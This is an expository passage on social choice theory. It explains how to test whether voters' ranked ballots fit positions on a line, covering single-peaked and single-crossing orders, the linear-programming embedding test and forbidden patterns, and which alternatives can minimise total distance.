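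A single-peaked axis is compatible if, for every pair of alternatives on which the first and last voters disagree, the one the first voter prefers is on the left. This is because, when x is to the left of y, the added first ballot ranks x above y and the added last ballot ranks y above x, so the voters in between may switch from x to y but not from y to x. Pairs on which all voters agree impose no restriction.

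The outside-in algorithm needs only one change to find a compatible axis. When it places two alternatives in the same round and the rule doesn't determine their sides, it puts the one that the first voter prefers on the left. For the two ballots above, a goes to the left of d in the first round, and b to the left of c in the second, giving a b c d. In the seven-voter example, voter 5 is first and prefers a to f, so a goes on the left. The order of the voters thus fixes the direction of the axis, with a at the same end as voter 5.

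Every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing has a compatible axis. Doignon and Falmagne prove this by induction, but it also follows from a theorem in the survey by Elkind and colleagues. By this theorem, one can add voters to any such profile so that every alternative is somebody's favourite and the profile remains single-crossing. In the enlarged profile, the first voter's ballot is itself a single-peaked axis. If it were not, the first voter would rank some x above y and y above z, while another voter j ranked y last of the three. Let i be a voter whose favourite is y. The first voter and j prefer x to y, but i doesn't, so i must come after j. The first voter and i prefer y to z, but j doesn't, so j must come after i, a contradiction.

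By the same argument from the other end, the last voter's ballot is also an axis. A common prefix must contain every voter's favourite, so the only one is the full set. There are therefore only two axes, and the last ballot must be the reverse of the first. Removing the other added voters leaves the original profile between an axis and its reverse, as the definition requires. In the example, the added voters are a b c d e f on the left and f e d c b a on the right, whose favourites are the two alternatives that none of the original seven voters ranked first. The pairs a–b, d–f and e–f, on which those seven voters agreed, now also switch.

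Knoblauch gets a usable order without sorting the voters first. Her method divides the alternatives into blocks, each with an order that is unique up to reversal, then reverses blocks where needed so that they all point the same way. Suppose c is left of b in one block, and a is left of d in another. The midpoint of one pair must be at least as far left as the midpoint of the other. So either every voter who prefers c to b also prefers a to d, or every voter who prefers a to d also prefers c to b. With the ballots b c a d and c b d a, neither is true, so one of the blocks must be the wrong way round. Reversing c b to b c gives the axis a b c d.

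If a profile has an embedding at all, any compatible axis will do for finding one, by another theorem of Doignon and Falmagne.

### The middle segment

One part of the order, the middle segment, is always unique, however many axes there are. Let p be the first voter's favourite and q the last voter's. The middle segment runs from p to q on the axis, including both. It contains exactly the alternatives that the first voter ranks at or above q and the last voter ranks at or above p, in the order they appear on the first voter's ballot.

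To prove this, take any single-peaked axis and suppose that p is to the left of q, reversing the axis if necessary.

- If x is between p and q, it is closer to p than q is, so the first voter prefers x to q. It is also closer to q than p is, so the last voter prefers x to p. Both voters therefore rank x high enough.
- If x is to the left of p, then p is between x and q, the last voter's favourite. The last voter prefers p to x, so x fails the test.
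- If x is to the right of q, then q is between p and x, and the first voter prefers q to x, so x fails again.

The test therefore picks out exactly the alternatives from p to q. The first voter's ranking falls steadily from p towards the right, so this voter's ballot lists these alternatives from left to right. The last voter's ballot lists them from right to left. If p and q are the same, that alternative is everybody's favourite, because the first and last voters both prefer it to every other alternative, and the preference between two alternatives can't switch and then switch back along the order of voters.

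In the example, voter 5 is first and voter 4 is last, so p is b and q is e.

| Voter | Ballot | Alternatives that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (first) | b a c d e f | at or above e: b, a, c, d, e |
| 4 (last) | e d f c b a | at or above b: e, d, f, c, b |

The alternatives in both lists are b, c, d and e, and voter 5 ranks them in that order. Once the voters are in order, this takes only O(m) time and doesn't require running the outside-in algorithm.

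The proof holds for every single-peaked axis, compatible or not. In the profile with the ballots b c a d and c b d a, the middle segment is b c, and the axis a c b d contains it in reverse. A compatible axis also fixes the segment's direction relative to the alternatives around it.

Every voter's favourite is in the middle segment, because every voter prefers one of its ends, p or q, to any alternative outside it. If x is to the left of p, the first voter prefers p to x because p is this voter's favourite, and the last voter does too, as shown in the proof. In a single-crossing profile, all voters share any preference that the first and last voters share, so every voter prefers p to x. Similarly, every voter prefers q to any alternative to the right of q. In the example, all seven voters prefer b to a and e to f.

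Anshelevich and Postl (2016), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, rely on this segment in a randomized rule that picks a winner from the ballots. They state without proof that its order is unique, and credit the result to Elkind and Faliszewski.

### Alternatives that can go on either side

The ballots may not determine the positions of alternatives outside the middle segment. Suppose we add a seventh alternative g to the example and all seven voters rank it last. The profile now has two common prefixes, the set of the original six alternatives and the full set, and therefore four axes: g a b c d e f, a b c d e f g and their reverses. All four are compatible, because no two voters disagree about g. If the original profile has an embedding, we can extend it by placing g very far to the left or right, and every voter will still rank g last. The ballots therefore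 don't determine which side g is on.

This can also happen with an alternative that does not come last overall. Suppose two voters have the ballots b c x a d and c b x d a. Both rank x third, below b and c. The order can be a x b c d or a b c x d, and x is not at an end of the axis in either.

To show that both orders have embeddings, Knoblauch starts with an embedding of the other four alternatives, with a, b, c and d at −4, −1, 1 and 4, and makes room for x by moving a and d outward by the same amount, for example 10 units, to −14 and 14. Their midpoint is still 0, so no voter's preference between a and d changes. The midpoints between the outer and inner alternatives only move away from the voters, so the other preferences among these four are also unchanged. x can now go at either −6 or 6. With x at 6, the voter at −1 is at distance 7 from x, 13 from a and 15 from d, and the voter at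 1 is at distance 5 from x, 13 from d and 15 from a. With x at −6, the two voters' distances to x are swapped, and the ballots are the same.

Knoblauch also counts the orders that embeddings of a 1-Euclidean profile can have. Let s be the number of alternatives that every voter ranks directly below the same set of other alternatives, not counting an alternative that everybody ranks first. If at least two ballots differ, there are 2^(s+1) orders, because each of these s alternatives can go on either side and the whole line can be reversed. If all ballots are the same, there are 2^(m−1). The table compares the number of single-peaked axes with the number of compatible ones, counting an axis and its reverse separately:

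| Profile | Single-peaked axes | Compatible axes |
|---|---|---|
| b c a d and c b d a | 4 | 2 |
| b c x a d and c b x d a | 8 | 4 |
| The seven example ballots | 2 | 2 |
| The seven ballots with g last | 4 | 4 |
| One ballot of six alternatives | 32 | 32 |

More ballots can settle an open position. Suppose an eighth voter, to the right of voter 4, votes e d f c b g a. This voter ranks a last, and the other seven rank g last, so a and g must be at opposite ends of the axis. The only axes left are a b c d e f g and its reverse. The middle segment is still b c d e, because the eighth voter's favourite is e, the same as voter 4's.

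## Testing whether positions on the line exist

The seven example ballots have both orders that a line would produce. Apart from reversal, the voters can only be in the order 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2, 4, and the alternatives in the order a b c d e f. The ballots may still have no embedding. Doignon and Falmagne (1994) showed that having both orders is necessary but not sufficient, because the distances between the alternatives also have to be consistent.

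### Both orders but no embedding

Chen and colleagues give a small profile that has both orders and no embedding. With letters in place of their numbers, the ballots are:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| First | c b a d e f |
| Second | c d b e f a |
| Third | e d c f b a |

The profile is single-peaked on the axis a b c d e f. The full set is the only set of candidates that every voter ranks on top, so the only other axis is the reverse. The profile is also single-crossing in the order shown. The first two voters disagree on four pairs and the last two on five, and these add up to the nine pairs on which the first and last voters disagree.

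Suppose there is an embedding with a on the far left, and let each letter also stand for the position of its alternative. The first voter prefers c to b, and so is to the right of the midpoint of b and c. The same voter prefers a to d, and so is to the left of the midpoint of a and d. The first midpoint is therefore to the left of the second, which means that b + c < a + d. The other two voters give similar inequalities:

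| Voter | To the right of the midpoint of | To the left of the midpoint of | Inequality | The same, as distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | b and c | a and d | b + c < a + d | b − a < d − c |
| Second | a and f | b and e | a + f < b + e | f − e < b − a |
| Third | d and e | c and f | d + e < c + f | d − c < f − e |

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c + d + e + f on both sides, so this sum would have to be smaller than itself. If f is on the far left instead, the mirrored argument gives the same contradiction.

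The last column shows where the conflict comes from. The gap between a and b must be narrower than the gap between c and d, which must be narrower than the gap between e and f, which must be narrower than the gap between a and b. The conflict requires all three voters, because any two voters with a common axis have an embedding.

*Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* explains the difference using a qualitative scale, which gives only the order of the alternatives, and a quantitative scale, which also fixes the distances between them. If the ballots are single-peaked, each one fits the order for some choice of distances, but an embedding needs one set of distances that fits all the ballots.

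Coombs knew in 1964 that a profile can have both orders and still have no embedding. His example had six alternatives and 16 voters with different ballots, the most that a single-crossing profile with six alternatives can contain. Profiles with both orders but no embedding are rare at the smallest size, three voters and six alternatives. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* counts 4,179 profiles of that size with both orders, and only 48 of them, about 1.1%, have no embedding.

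### Writing the ballots as linear inequalities

By definition, an embedding must put voter i, at position xᵢ, nearer to a than to b whenever the voter prefers a to b. In symbols, |xᵢ − a| < |xᵢ − b|. The absolute values make this condition awkward to solve, but if we know the axis, we can replace it with a condition on a midpoint. For every voter i and every pair of alternatives with a to the left of b on the axis:

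- xᵢ < (a + b)/2 if voter i prefers a to b
- xᵢ > (a + b)/2 if voter i prefers b to a

We also need a < b for each pair of neighbours on the axis, so that the alternatives stay in order.

These conditions are all linear, meaning they contain only sums of the unknown positions multiplied by fixed numbers. Finding positions that satisfy all these linear inequalities is a linear program. Most linear programs also maximise or minimise something, such as profit or cost, but here any solution will do.

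With n voters and m alternatives there are n + m unknowns and n × m(m − 1)/2 midpoint inequalities, one for each voter and pair of alternatives. The seven example ballots give 13 unknowns and 105 inequalities. Many of the inequalities are redundant, because a whole ballot is correct if each alternative on it is nearer to the voter than the next one. Comparing only neighbours on each ballot leaves n(m − 1) midpoint inequalities, or 35 in the example.

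Standard methods for linear programs work with "at most" rather than "less than". Elkind and colleagues therefore require a margin of 1, so the first condition becomes xᵢ + 1 ≤ (a + b)/2 and the others change in the same way. This doesn't exclude any profile. Every strict inequality in an embedding holds with some margin, and if the smallest is δ, multiplying all positions by 1/δ makes the smallest margin 1 and leaves every ballot unchanged.

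### Solving the example

The seven ballots are few enough to solve by hand. It helps to leave the voters out at first and look for positions of the alternatives at which every voter has somewhere to stand. A voter to the right of one midpoint and to the left of another can have a place only if the first midpoint is to the left of the second. Most of these conditions hold automatically for any positions in the order a b c d e f. For example, the midpoint of a and c is always to the left of the midpoint of b and c. Only five conditions restrict the distances:

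| Voter | Preferences used | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | c over b, a over e | b − a < e − c |
| 1 | e over a, c over d | e − d < c − a |
| 6 | d over c, a over f | c − a < f − d |
| 6 | e over b, a over f | b − a < f − e |
| 2 | f over b, d over e | f − e < d − b |

Equal gaps fail both of voter 6's conditions, since the two sides would be equal. A slightly wider gap between e and f is enough to fix this. With a at 0, b at 2, c at 4, d at 6, e at 8 and f at 11, all five conditions hold, and each voter can stand anywhere between the two nearest midpoints on either side:

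| Voter | Nearest midpoint on the left | Nearest midpoint on the right | Position | Position × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (a, b) | 2 (a, c) | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 (a, c) | 3 (b, c and a, d) | 2.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 (b, c and a, d) | 4 (b, d and a, e) | 3.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 (b, d and a, e) | 5 (c, d and b, e) | 4.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 5 (c, d and b, e) | 5.5 (a, f) | 5.25 | 21 |
| 2 | 6.5 (b, f) | 7 (d, e) | 6.75 | 27 |
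| 4 | 7.5 (c, f) | 8.5 (d, f) | 8 | 32 |

Voters 6 and 2 have the smallest margin, each 0.25 from the nearest midpoint. Multiplying all positions by 4 raises this margin to the required 1 and puts the alternatives at 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 44. Voter 6, at 21, is then at distance 3 from d, 5 from c, 11 from e, 13 from b, 21 from a and 23 from f, which gives the ballot d c e b a f. The positions also give the other six ballots correctly, so the example profile is 1-Euclidean.

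Many embeddings satisfy the inequalities. For example, if a, b, c, d and e stay at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, f can be anywhere strictly between 10 and 12. The inequalities rule out some distances, but the vote counter cannot determine the true embedding from the ballots.

If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some of them add up to a contradiction, possibly after each is multiplied by a positive number. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem on linear inequalities. The number of inequalities needed is at most one more than the number of unknowns. The profile with three voters and six alternatives has nine unknowns, and its contradiction uses only six midpoint inequalities, two for each voter. Anyone can check such a proof by arithmetic, without trusting the program that found it.

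### Why one compatible axis is enough

The midpoint inequalities depend on the axis. An embedding's axis must be compatible with the profile, but a profile may have many compatible axes. Adding an alternative g that every voter ranks last gives the example four compatible axes. If ten more alternatives came after g, in the same order on every ballot, there would be 4,096. A vote counter who found no solution for one axis might seem to need to try the others.

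Doignon and Falmagne proved that if a profile has an embedding, it has one for every compatible axis. So if the linear program fails for one compatible axis, it fails for all of them, and the profile is not 1-Euclidean.

The theorem follows from two facts about common prefixes. First, compatible axes with the same direction differ very little. If we order the common prefixes from smallest to largest, each one adds alternatives to the one before.

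- If it adds several alternatives, some voters rank one of them last in the enlarged set and other voters rank another one last, since otherwise there would be a common prefix in between. These two alternatives are at opposite ends of the enlarged set. The preference between them switches exactly once along the order of voters, so the first and last voters disagree about them, and compatibility decides which one goes on the left. That settles the sides of all the alternatives added with them.
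- If it adds a single alternative, that alternative can go on either side.

Two compatible axes with the same direction can therefore differ only in the sides of alternatives that were added alone.

Second, such an alternative can change sides without affecting any ballot. As in Knoblauch's example with x, moving all the lower-ranked alternatives outward by the same large distance makes room for it on either side. Repeating this for each alternative on the wrong side turns an embedding with one compatible axis into an embedding with any other compatible axis.

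The complete test for a 1-Euclidean profile is therefore:

1. Sort the voters by signed Kendall tau distance. If there is no single-crossing order, there is no embedding.
2. Build a compatible axis from the outside in. If there is no single-peaked axis, there is no embedding.
3. Write down the midpoint inequalities for this axis and solve the linear program. A solution is an embedding, and if there is none, the profile is not 1-Euclidean.

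The first two steps take little more time than reading the ballots, so solving the linear program takes nearly all the running time. This can be done in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The well-known simplex method is fast in practice but needs exponentially many steps on some specially constructed inputs. Knoblauch therefore uses the ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan proved in 1980 to run in polynomial time. Elkind and colleagues note that the corresponding test in two or more dimensions is NP-hard, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

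### Three algorithms compared

Researchers have published three polynomial-time tests, in 1994, 2010 and 2014. All of them end with a linear program, but they prepare it differently.

Doignon and Falmagne's algorithm finds the order of the voters and uses it to choose a compatible axis, as above. Elkind and colleagues present this version, and call its way of combining the two orders "particularly elegant".

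Knoblauch starts with the alternatives. Her algorithm first counts the different ballots and stops if there are more than a line can produce. Then it finds any single-peaked axis and uses the method in the previous section to make the directions of its blocks agree. It leaves out every block with only one alternative, so the linear program has to place only the alternatives in the larger blocks. If the program finds a solution, the algorithm puts the omitted alternatives back one at a time by moving the outer alternatives outward.

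Like the solution by hand above, Knoblauch's linear program leaves out the voters, so its unknowns are the positions of at most m alternatives instead of n + m. It can have many more inequalities, though, because each voter can add one for every pair of a midpoint on their left and a midpoint on their right. Knoblauch bounds the number of inequalities by m⁶, which is 46,656 for six alternatives. The algorithm then places each voter in the interval that the midpoints leave open.

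Elkind and Faliszewski first find the single-crossing order of the voters, then use its properties to place the voters and alternatives on the line. They present this as an alternative to Knoblauch's algorithm.

Neither of the later papers cites the first, although it had already solved the problem. Elkind and colleagues suggest that this may be because Doignon and Falmagne used the vocabulary of psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and wrote about "unidimensional unfolding representations". Economists and computer scientists working on voting used other words for the same things and did not know of the paper until fairly recently.

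Knoblauch also showed that principal component analysis cannot replace the test, because its one-dimensional version can fail to give an embedding when one exists. This common statistical technique summarises data along the directions in which they vary most, and researchers have used it to place the alternatives of a profile in a space with few dimensions. Knoblauch's counterexample has two voters, with the ballots a b c and b c a. These have an embedding with a, b and c in that order, but principal component analysis puts b and c at the same point, so no voter could prefer one to the other.

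### When the two orders are enough

Some profiles are so small that the linear program is unnecessary. Two voters need only a common single-peaked axis, and *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* proves this with an algorithm that builds an embedding directly. It works from the inside out. Voters 5 and 4, at the two ends of the example order, show how:

- The algorithm places the middle segment first, one unit apart, with b at 1, c at 2, d at 3 and e at 4. Voter 5 goes one unit beyond one end, at 0, and voter 4 one unit beyond the other, at 5.
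- Voter 4's ballot, e d f c b a, ranks the unplaced alternative f between d, at distance 2, and c, at distance 3. The algorithm puts f at distance 2.5 on the outer side of voter 4, at 7.5.
- Voter 5's ballot, b a c d e f, ranks a between b, at distance 1, and c, at distance 2. So a goes at distance 1.5 on the outer side of voter 5, at −1.5.

The positions now match both ballots. In general, the algorithm alternates between the two voters, each time placing alternatives that one voter ranks between others already on the line. If neither voter has such an alternative, it places the next alternative on voter 4's ballot farther out than all the others.

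Placing an alternative to fit one voter's ballot never violates the other's. If both voters ranked an unplaced alternative above something already on the line, no axis would fit both ballots. So whenever one voter ranks a new alternative between placed ones, the other ranks it below all of them. The algorithm puts it on the side farther from this other voter, where it is farther from them than everything placed before.

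For profiles with up to five alternatives, the same paper shows by exhaustive computer search that having both orders is enough for positions on the line to exist, however many voters there are. Voters with identical ballots can stand at the same point, so the search only needed profiles in which all ballots differ, and a single-crossing profile with five alternatives has at most 11 different ballots. The alternatives can be renamed so that one ballot is 1 2 3 4 5. Only 69 of the other 119 rankings share a single-peaked axis with that ballot, so the search could leave out the remaining 50.

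This left nearly 30,000 five-alternative profiles that had both orders. The optimisation program CPLEX found an embedding for every one. CPLEX accepts conditions on absolute values, so the researchers could give it the definition of an embedding directly, without finding an axis first. They then separately checked each voter's distances to the alternatives against that voter's ballot.

The search and the two-voter result together prove that any profile with both orders but no embedding needs at least three voters and six alternatives, so the profile at the start of this section is as small as possible. Its cycle of gaps uses three gaps that share no endpoints, which takes six alternatives.

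### No finite list of forbidden patterns

Single-peaked profiles can be recognised by checking for two forbidden patterns, and single-crossing profiles by checking for another two. Chen and colleagues proved that no finite list of forbidden patterns is enough to recognise 1-Euclidean profiles, so adding the three-voter profile and a few more to these four would not work.

For each number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a profile with 2k voters and 4k alternatives. It has no embedding, but removing any one voter, whichever it is, leaves a profile that does have one. For k = 2, with letters in place of their numbers, the profile is:

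| Voter | Ballot | Preferences used | Condition on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | d c e b a f g h | e over b, a over f | b − a < f − e |
| Second | d e f c b a g h | f over c, d over e | f − e < d − c |
| Third | f e g d c h b a | g over d, c over h | d − c < h − g |
| Fourth | f e d c b g h a | h over a, b over g | h − g < b − a |

This works the same way as the three-voter profile. The only axis, up to reversal, is a b c d e f g h, which divides into four pairs of neighbours: a and b, c and d, e and f, and g and h. Each voter requires the gap in one pair to be narrower than the gap in another, and the four requirements form a cycle. In general, there are 2k pairs and 2k voters, and each voter adds one link to a cycle of length 2k.

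Removing one voter breaks the cycle. Without the fourth voter, for example, each gap in a chain only has to be wider than the one before it, and a, b, c, d, e, f, g and h can be at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15. The four gaps, from left to right, are then 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the first three voters are at 3.75, 5.25 and 8.25. The fourth voter can't be added, because the gap between g and h would then have to be narrower than the gap between a and b.

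The cycle is enough to show that a profile has no embedding. Showing that each smaller profile does have one is hard and takes up most of the paper. The ballots also impose many other conditions on the distances, and these must not create a second contradiction. Chen and colleagues had to give a separate embedding for each voter who might be removed, and check it case by case.

The theorem follows from these profiles. Suppose that a finite list of patterns was complete, and that its largest pattern had t voters. A profile in the sequence with more than t voters has no embedding, so it contains a pattern from the list, and at least one of its voters is not part of that pattern. Removing this voter leaves the pattern intact, so the smaller profile should have no embedding either. But it does have one, so the list can't be complete.

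Checking small groups of voters therefore cannot replace the full test in general. With k = 51, the profile has 102 voters and 204 alternatives, and every group of 101 voters has an embedding, but the whole electorate has none. The theorem rules out one finite list of patterns that works for every number of alternatives. If that number is fixed, there are only finitely many possible ballots, so a finite list must exist.

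### Can the linear program be avoided?

The algorithms for the two orders only compare and sort. Elkind and colleagues asked in 2022 whether 1-Euclidean profiles also have a purely combinatorial test, one that doesn't require solving a linear program. They remarked that the infinite number of forbidden patterns may make such a test harder to find. One could still exist, since an algorithm could look for a cycle of any length without listing all possible cycles in advance.

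But not every contradiction is a simple cycle of single gaps. Elkind and colleagues give another profile with three voters and six alternatives that has both orders on the axis a b c d e f but no embedding. One voter's ballot requires e − c < b − a, the second requires c − a < f − d, and the third requires f − d < e − b. These stretches overlap, and some contain several gaps. Together, the last two conditions give c − a < e − b. Subtracting the shared stretch from b to c leaves b − a < e − c, which contradicts the first condition. A combinatorial algorithm would also have to find conflicts like this, which appear only after adding and subtracting stretches.

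No such algorithm appears to have been published by December 2026. The inside-out method avoids linear programming, but only for two voters.

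## Which alternatives can have the lowest total distance

The seven example ballots have many embeddings with different total distances, so solving the linear program does not show which alternative is optimal. But Anshelevich and Postl proved that, on a line, the ballots alone are always enough to identify two alternatives, at least one of which is optimal whichever embedding is the true one.

The proof first rules out every alternative except the median voter's favourite and its two neighbours on the axis. It then rules out one of the neighbours by counting voters.

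### Total distance falls toward the median voter

Suppose seven voters live along a street and a bus stop can stand anywhere on it. Their total walking distance is lowest when the stop is at the fourth voter's home. Moving the stop one metre to the right shortens the walk by a metre for everyone who lives at its new position or farther right, and lengthens it by at most a metre for everyone else. If the move does not take the stop past the fourth voter, at least four walks get shorter and at most three get longer, so the total falls by at least a metre. Once the stop is at or past the fourth voter, each further metre lengthens at least four walks and shortens at most three, so the total rises.

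The same argument works for any odd number of voters. The total distance is lowest at the median voter's position and rises steadily on both sides.

If the number of voters is even, half of them are on each side of any point between the two middle voters. Moving the stop between these two voters brings it closer to half of the voters and farther from the other half by the same amount, so the total distance stays the same. The total rises as the stop moves outward past either middle voter, as before.

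Babashah, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric*, give an exact formula for the rise. Write T(y) for the total distance to a point y and m for the position of the median voter. For an odd number of voters,

T(y) = T(m) + |y − m| + 2 × (the sum of the distances from y to the voters between m and y).

The middle term is the median voter's distance from y. The other voters form two equal groups, one on each side of the median voter. If no voter is between m and y, choosing y instead of m increases one group's total distance by exactly as much as it reduces the other's. For a voter between m and y, the distance falls by less than |y − m|, or even rises, and the shortfall is twice that voter's distance from y. An alternative can therefore have a high total distance because it is far from the median voter, or because other voters are just past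 the median voter on its side and still far from the alternative.

### The median voter's favourite and its neighbours

There may be no alternative exactly at the median voter's position. Let L be the nearest alternative to the left of the median voter and R the nearest to the right. No alternative to the left of L has a lower total distance than L, and none to the right of R has a lower total distance than R, so L or R is optimal. If there are no alternatives on one side, the nearest one on the other side is optimal.

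The vote counter doesn't know the positions, but does know the median voter's favourite, X. Everything to the left of L is farther from the median voter than L, and everything to the right of R is farther than R, so X must be either L or R, and the other one is next to X on the axis. Let Y be the left neighbour of X and Z the right neighbour. If X is to the left of the median voter, L and R are X and Z. If X is to the right, they are Y and X. In both cases X, Y or Z is optimal. This is the first of Anshelevich and Postl's two lemmas.

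In the example, the median voter is voter 1, whose favourite is c. The axis is a b c d e f, so X is c, Y is b and Z is d. The alternatives a, e and f cannot have the lowest total distance.

All three must stay on the list for now, because the ballots may not determine whether X is to the left or right of the median voter. In the embedding from the previous section, c is at 16 and voter 1 is to its right, at 18. The same ballots also fit an embedding with a to f at 0, 16, 36, 40, 60 and 80 and voters 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2 and 4 at 12, 19, 27, 32, 39, 49 and 59. There, voter 1 is to the left of c, between b and c.

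### Counting who prefers each neighbour

The second lemma states that, of X's neighbours Y and Z, the one that fewer voters prefer to X cannot beat X.

In the example, voters 5 and 3 prefer b to c, and voters 6, 2 and 4 prefer d to c. The smaller number belongs to b, so b should have a higher total than c in every embedding. To see why, let D be the distance between b and c, and compare each voter's distance to the two:

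- Voters 6, 2 and 4 prefer d to c. They are to the right of the midpoint of c and d, and therefore to the right of c. To reach b from there, they have to go past c and then D farther, so each of them is nearer to c by exactly D.
- Voters 5 and 3 prefer b to c. They are nearer to b, but by at most D, because D is the whole distance between the two.
- Voters 7 and 1 prefer c to b, so they are nearer to c by some amount.

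The total distance for b is higher than for c by at least 3D − 2D = D, plus whatever voters 7 and 1 add, so b can't be optimal.

If y voters prefer Y to X and z voters prefer Z to X, the total for Y exceeds the total for X by more than (z − y) times the distance between X and Y. Anshelevich and Postl conclude that Y cannot have a lower total than X if y is at most z. When ballots are strict, as they are here, Y's total is then strictly higher, because the median voter ranks X first and is therefore nearer to X than to Y. The same argument with left and right exchanged rules out Z if z is at most y.

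The vote counter therefore has three cases:

| Numbers | Alternatives left |
|---|---|
| More voters prefer Z to X than Y to X | X and Z |
| More voters prefer Y to X than Z to X | X and Y |
| The two numbers are equal | X |

If X has no neighbour on one side, the number for that side is zero.

If as many voters prefer X's left neighbour to X as prefer its right neighbour to X, both neighbours have a higher total distance than X, so X is optimal. For example, three voters with the ballots a b c, b a c and c b a fit on a line at 1, 2 and 4, with their favourites at the same points. The median voter's favourite is b. One voter prefers a to b and one prefers c to b, so b is optimal in every embedding on a line, whatever the distances.

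*Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (Banihashem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a second proof, which divides the voters by their favourite among X, Y and Z. The numbers are the same. On a line, a voter who prefers Y to X is to the left of X and therefore also prefers Y to Z, so Y is their favourite of the three.

Once the voters and alternatives are in order, the counting takes one pass through the ballots, so the reduction is a convenient first stage for methods that use further information. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023), for example, also uses voters' reports of which alternatives they find acceptable. It calls the reduction the "elimination step" and follows it with a weighted vote between the two remaining alternatives. The paper covers general spaces as well as lines.

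### Ties and outer alternatives

With an odd number of voters, every optimal alternative is on the shortlist. The total distance strictly decreases up to the median voter and strictly increases after that, so only L and R can have the lowest total, though they may tie.

With an even number of voters, the shortlist still contains an optimal alternative but may leave out others that tie with it. Suppose two voters stand at 0 and 10, with a at 1, b at 4 and c at 9. The ballots are a b c and c b a, and each alternative has a total distance of 10 because all three lie between the voters. Either voter can serve as the median voter. If we take the first, X is a and the shortlist is a and b, which leaves out c. If we take the second, X is c and the shortlist is b and c, which leaves out a.

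In this small profile, b is optimal in every embedding. The first voter is to the left of the midpoint of a and b, and therefore to the left of b. The second voter is to the right of b for the same reason. So b always lies between the two voters. Both shortlists include b, although neither voter ranks it first.

If a neighbour of X lies outside the middle segment, which alternative it is may depend on the axis the vote counter uses, but it never reaches the shortlist. Every voter prefers X to this neighbour, so its total distance is higher than X's. The count also excludes it, because its number is zero and the other neighbour's number can't be smaller.

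The published versions of the reduction handle the outer alternatives differently. Babashah and colleagues first delete every alternative that all voters rank below some other one, leaving exactly the middle segment. Banihashem and colleagues delete fewer alternatives, keeping a common prefix and ordering the alternatives inside it.

### Two embeddings with different winners

The example ballots leave c and d. Neither can be removed, because each of them is optimal in some embedding. Here are two embeddings with the voters in their usual order:

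| Voter | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 17.5 | 21 |
| Second embedding | 4.8 | 9 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 19 | 24 | 25 |

The alternatives have these positions and total distances:

| Alternative | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding, position | 0 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| First embedding, total | 81.5 | 55.5 | **37.5** | 40.5 | 72.5 | 128.5 |
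| Second embedding, position | 0 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Second embedding, total | 110.8 | 56.2 | 53.2 | **47.2** | 88.7 | 158.7 |

Both embeddings reproduce all seven ballots. In the second, for example, voter 7 is at distance 4.2 from c, 5.2 from b, 5.8 from d, 14.2 from a, 14.3 from e and 24.3 from f, which gives the ballot c b d a e f. Some of the distances are nearly equal, but a ballot records only their order. The ballots are therefore not enough to tell the two embeddings apart, even though c is optimal in the first and d in the second.

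In the first embedding, the total distance at voter 1's position is 35.5. Alternative c is 2 away from voter 1 with no voters between them, so its total is 35.5 + 2 = 37.5. Alternative d is 3 away from voter 1, and voter 6 is between them at distance 1 from d, so its total is 35.5 + 3 + 2 × 1 = 40.5.

In the second embedding, the total at voter 1's position is 40. Voter 1 is still nearer to c, at distance 4.8, than to d, at 5.2. But voter 7 is now close to voter 1, between voter 1 and c, and its distance of 4.2 from c adds 8.4 to c's total, bringing it to 53.2. Voter 6 is again at distance 1 from d and adds only 2, so d's total is 47.2.

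The Condorcet winner is c in both embeddings, since four of the seven voters prefer it to d. In the second embedding, two of these four, voters 7 and 1, are only slightly closer to c than to d, while the three voters who prefer d are much closer to d. Voter 6 is 9 from c and 1 from d, and voters 2 and 4 are each 10 closer to d than to c.

### Testing whether an alternative can ever win

The second embedding proves that d can win. If no such embedding is known, the vote counter needs a method that either finds one or proves that none exists. The linear program that tests for an embedding is a good starting point, but it needs an extra condition that d has a lower total distance than c, and this condition is not linear. The distance from a voter at v to c is v − c if the voter is to the right of c and c − v if the voter is to the left, and the voter's side isn't known in advance.

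Fixing the sides solves this problem. Suppose we decide, for every voter, whether the voter is to the left or right of c, and the same for d. Every distance to c or d is then a sum or difference of positions, and so are the two totals. We can add these side conditions to the program, together with the condition

(total distance of d) + 1 ≤ (total distance of c).

As in the test for an embedding, requiring a margin of 1 loses no generality. Any solution is an embedding in which d beats c. If the number of voters is odd, d is the only optimal alternative in that embedding, because no alternative outside the shortlist can be optimal.

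Because the order of the voters is known, each case is determined by how many voters are to the left of c and how many are to the left of d. With n voters there are at most (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cases, which is 36 for seven voters. If the linear program has no solution in any of these cases, d can never beat c.

The ballots rule out most of the cases in the example:

| Alternative | Certainly to its left | Either side | Certainly to its right |
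|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 and 3, who prefer b to c | 7 and 1 | 6, 2 and 4, who prefer d to c |
| d | 5, 3, 7 and 1, who prefer c to d | 6 and 2 | 4, who prefers e to d |

Two, three or four voters can be to the left of c, and four, five or six to the left of d, which leaves nine programs.

Six of these can't have a solution. If voter 7 is to the left of c, then voters 5, 3 and 7 are each nearer to c than to d by the full distance between c and d. Voters 6, 2 and 4 are each nearer to d by at most that distance, and voter 1 is nearer to c, so c has the lower total. If voter 1 is to the left of c, so is voter 7, and c again has the lower total. So d can win only if voter 7 is between c and d, as in the second embedding but not the first.

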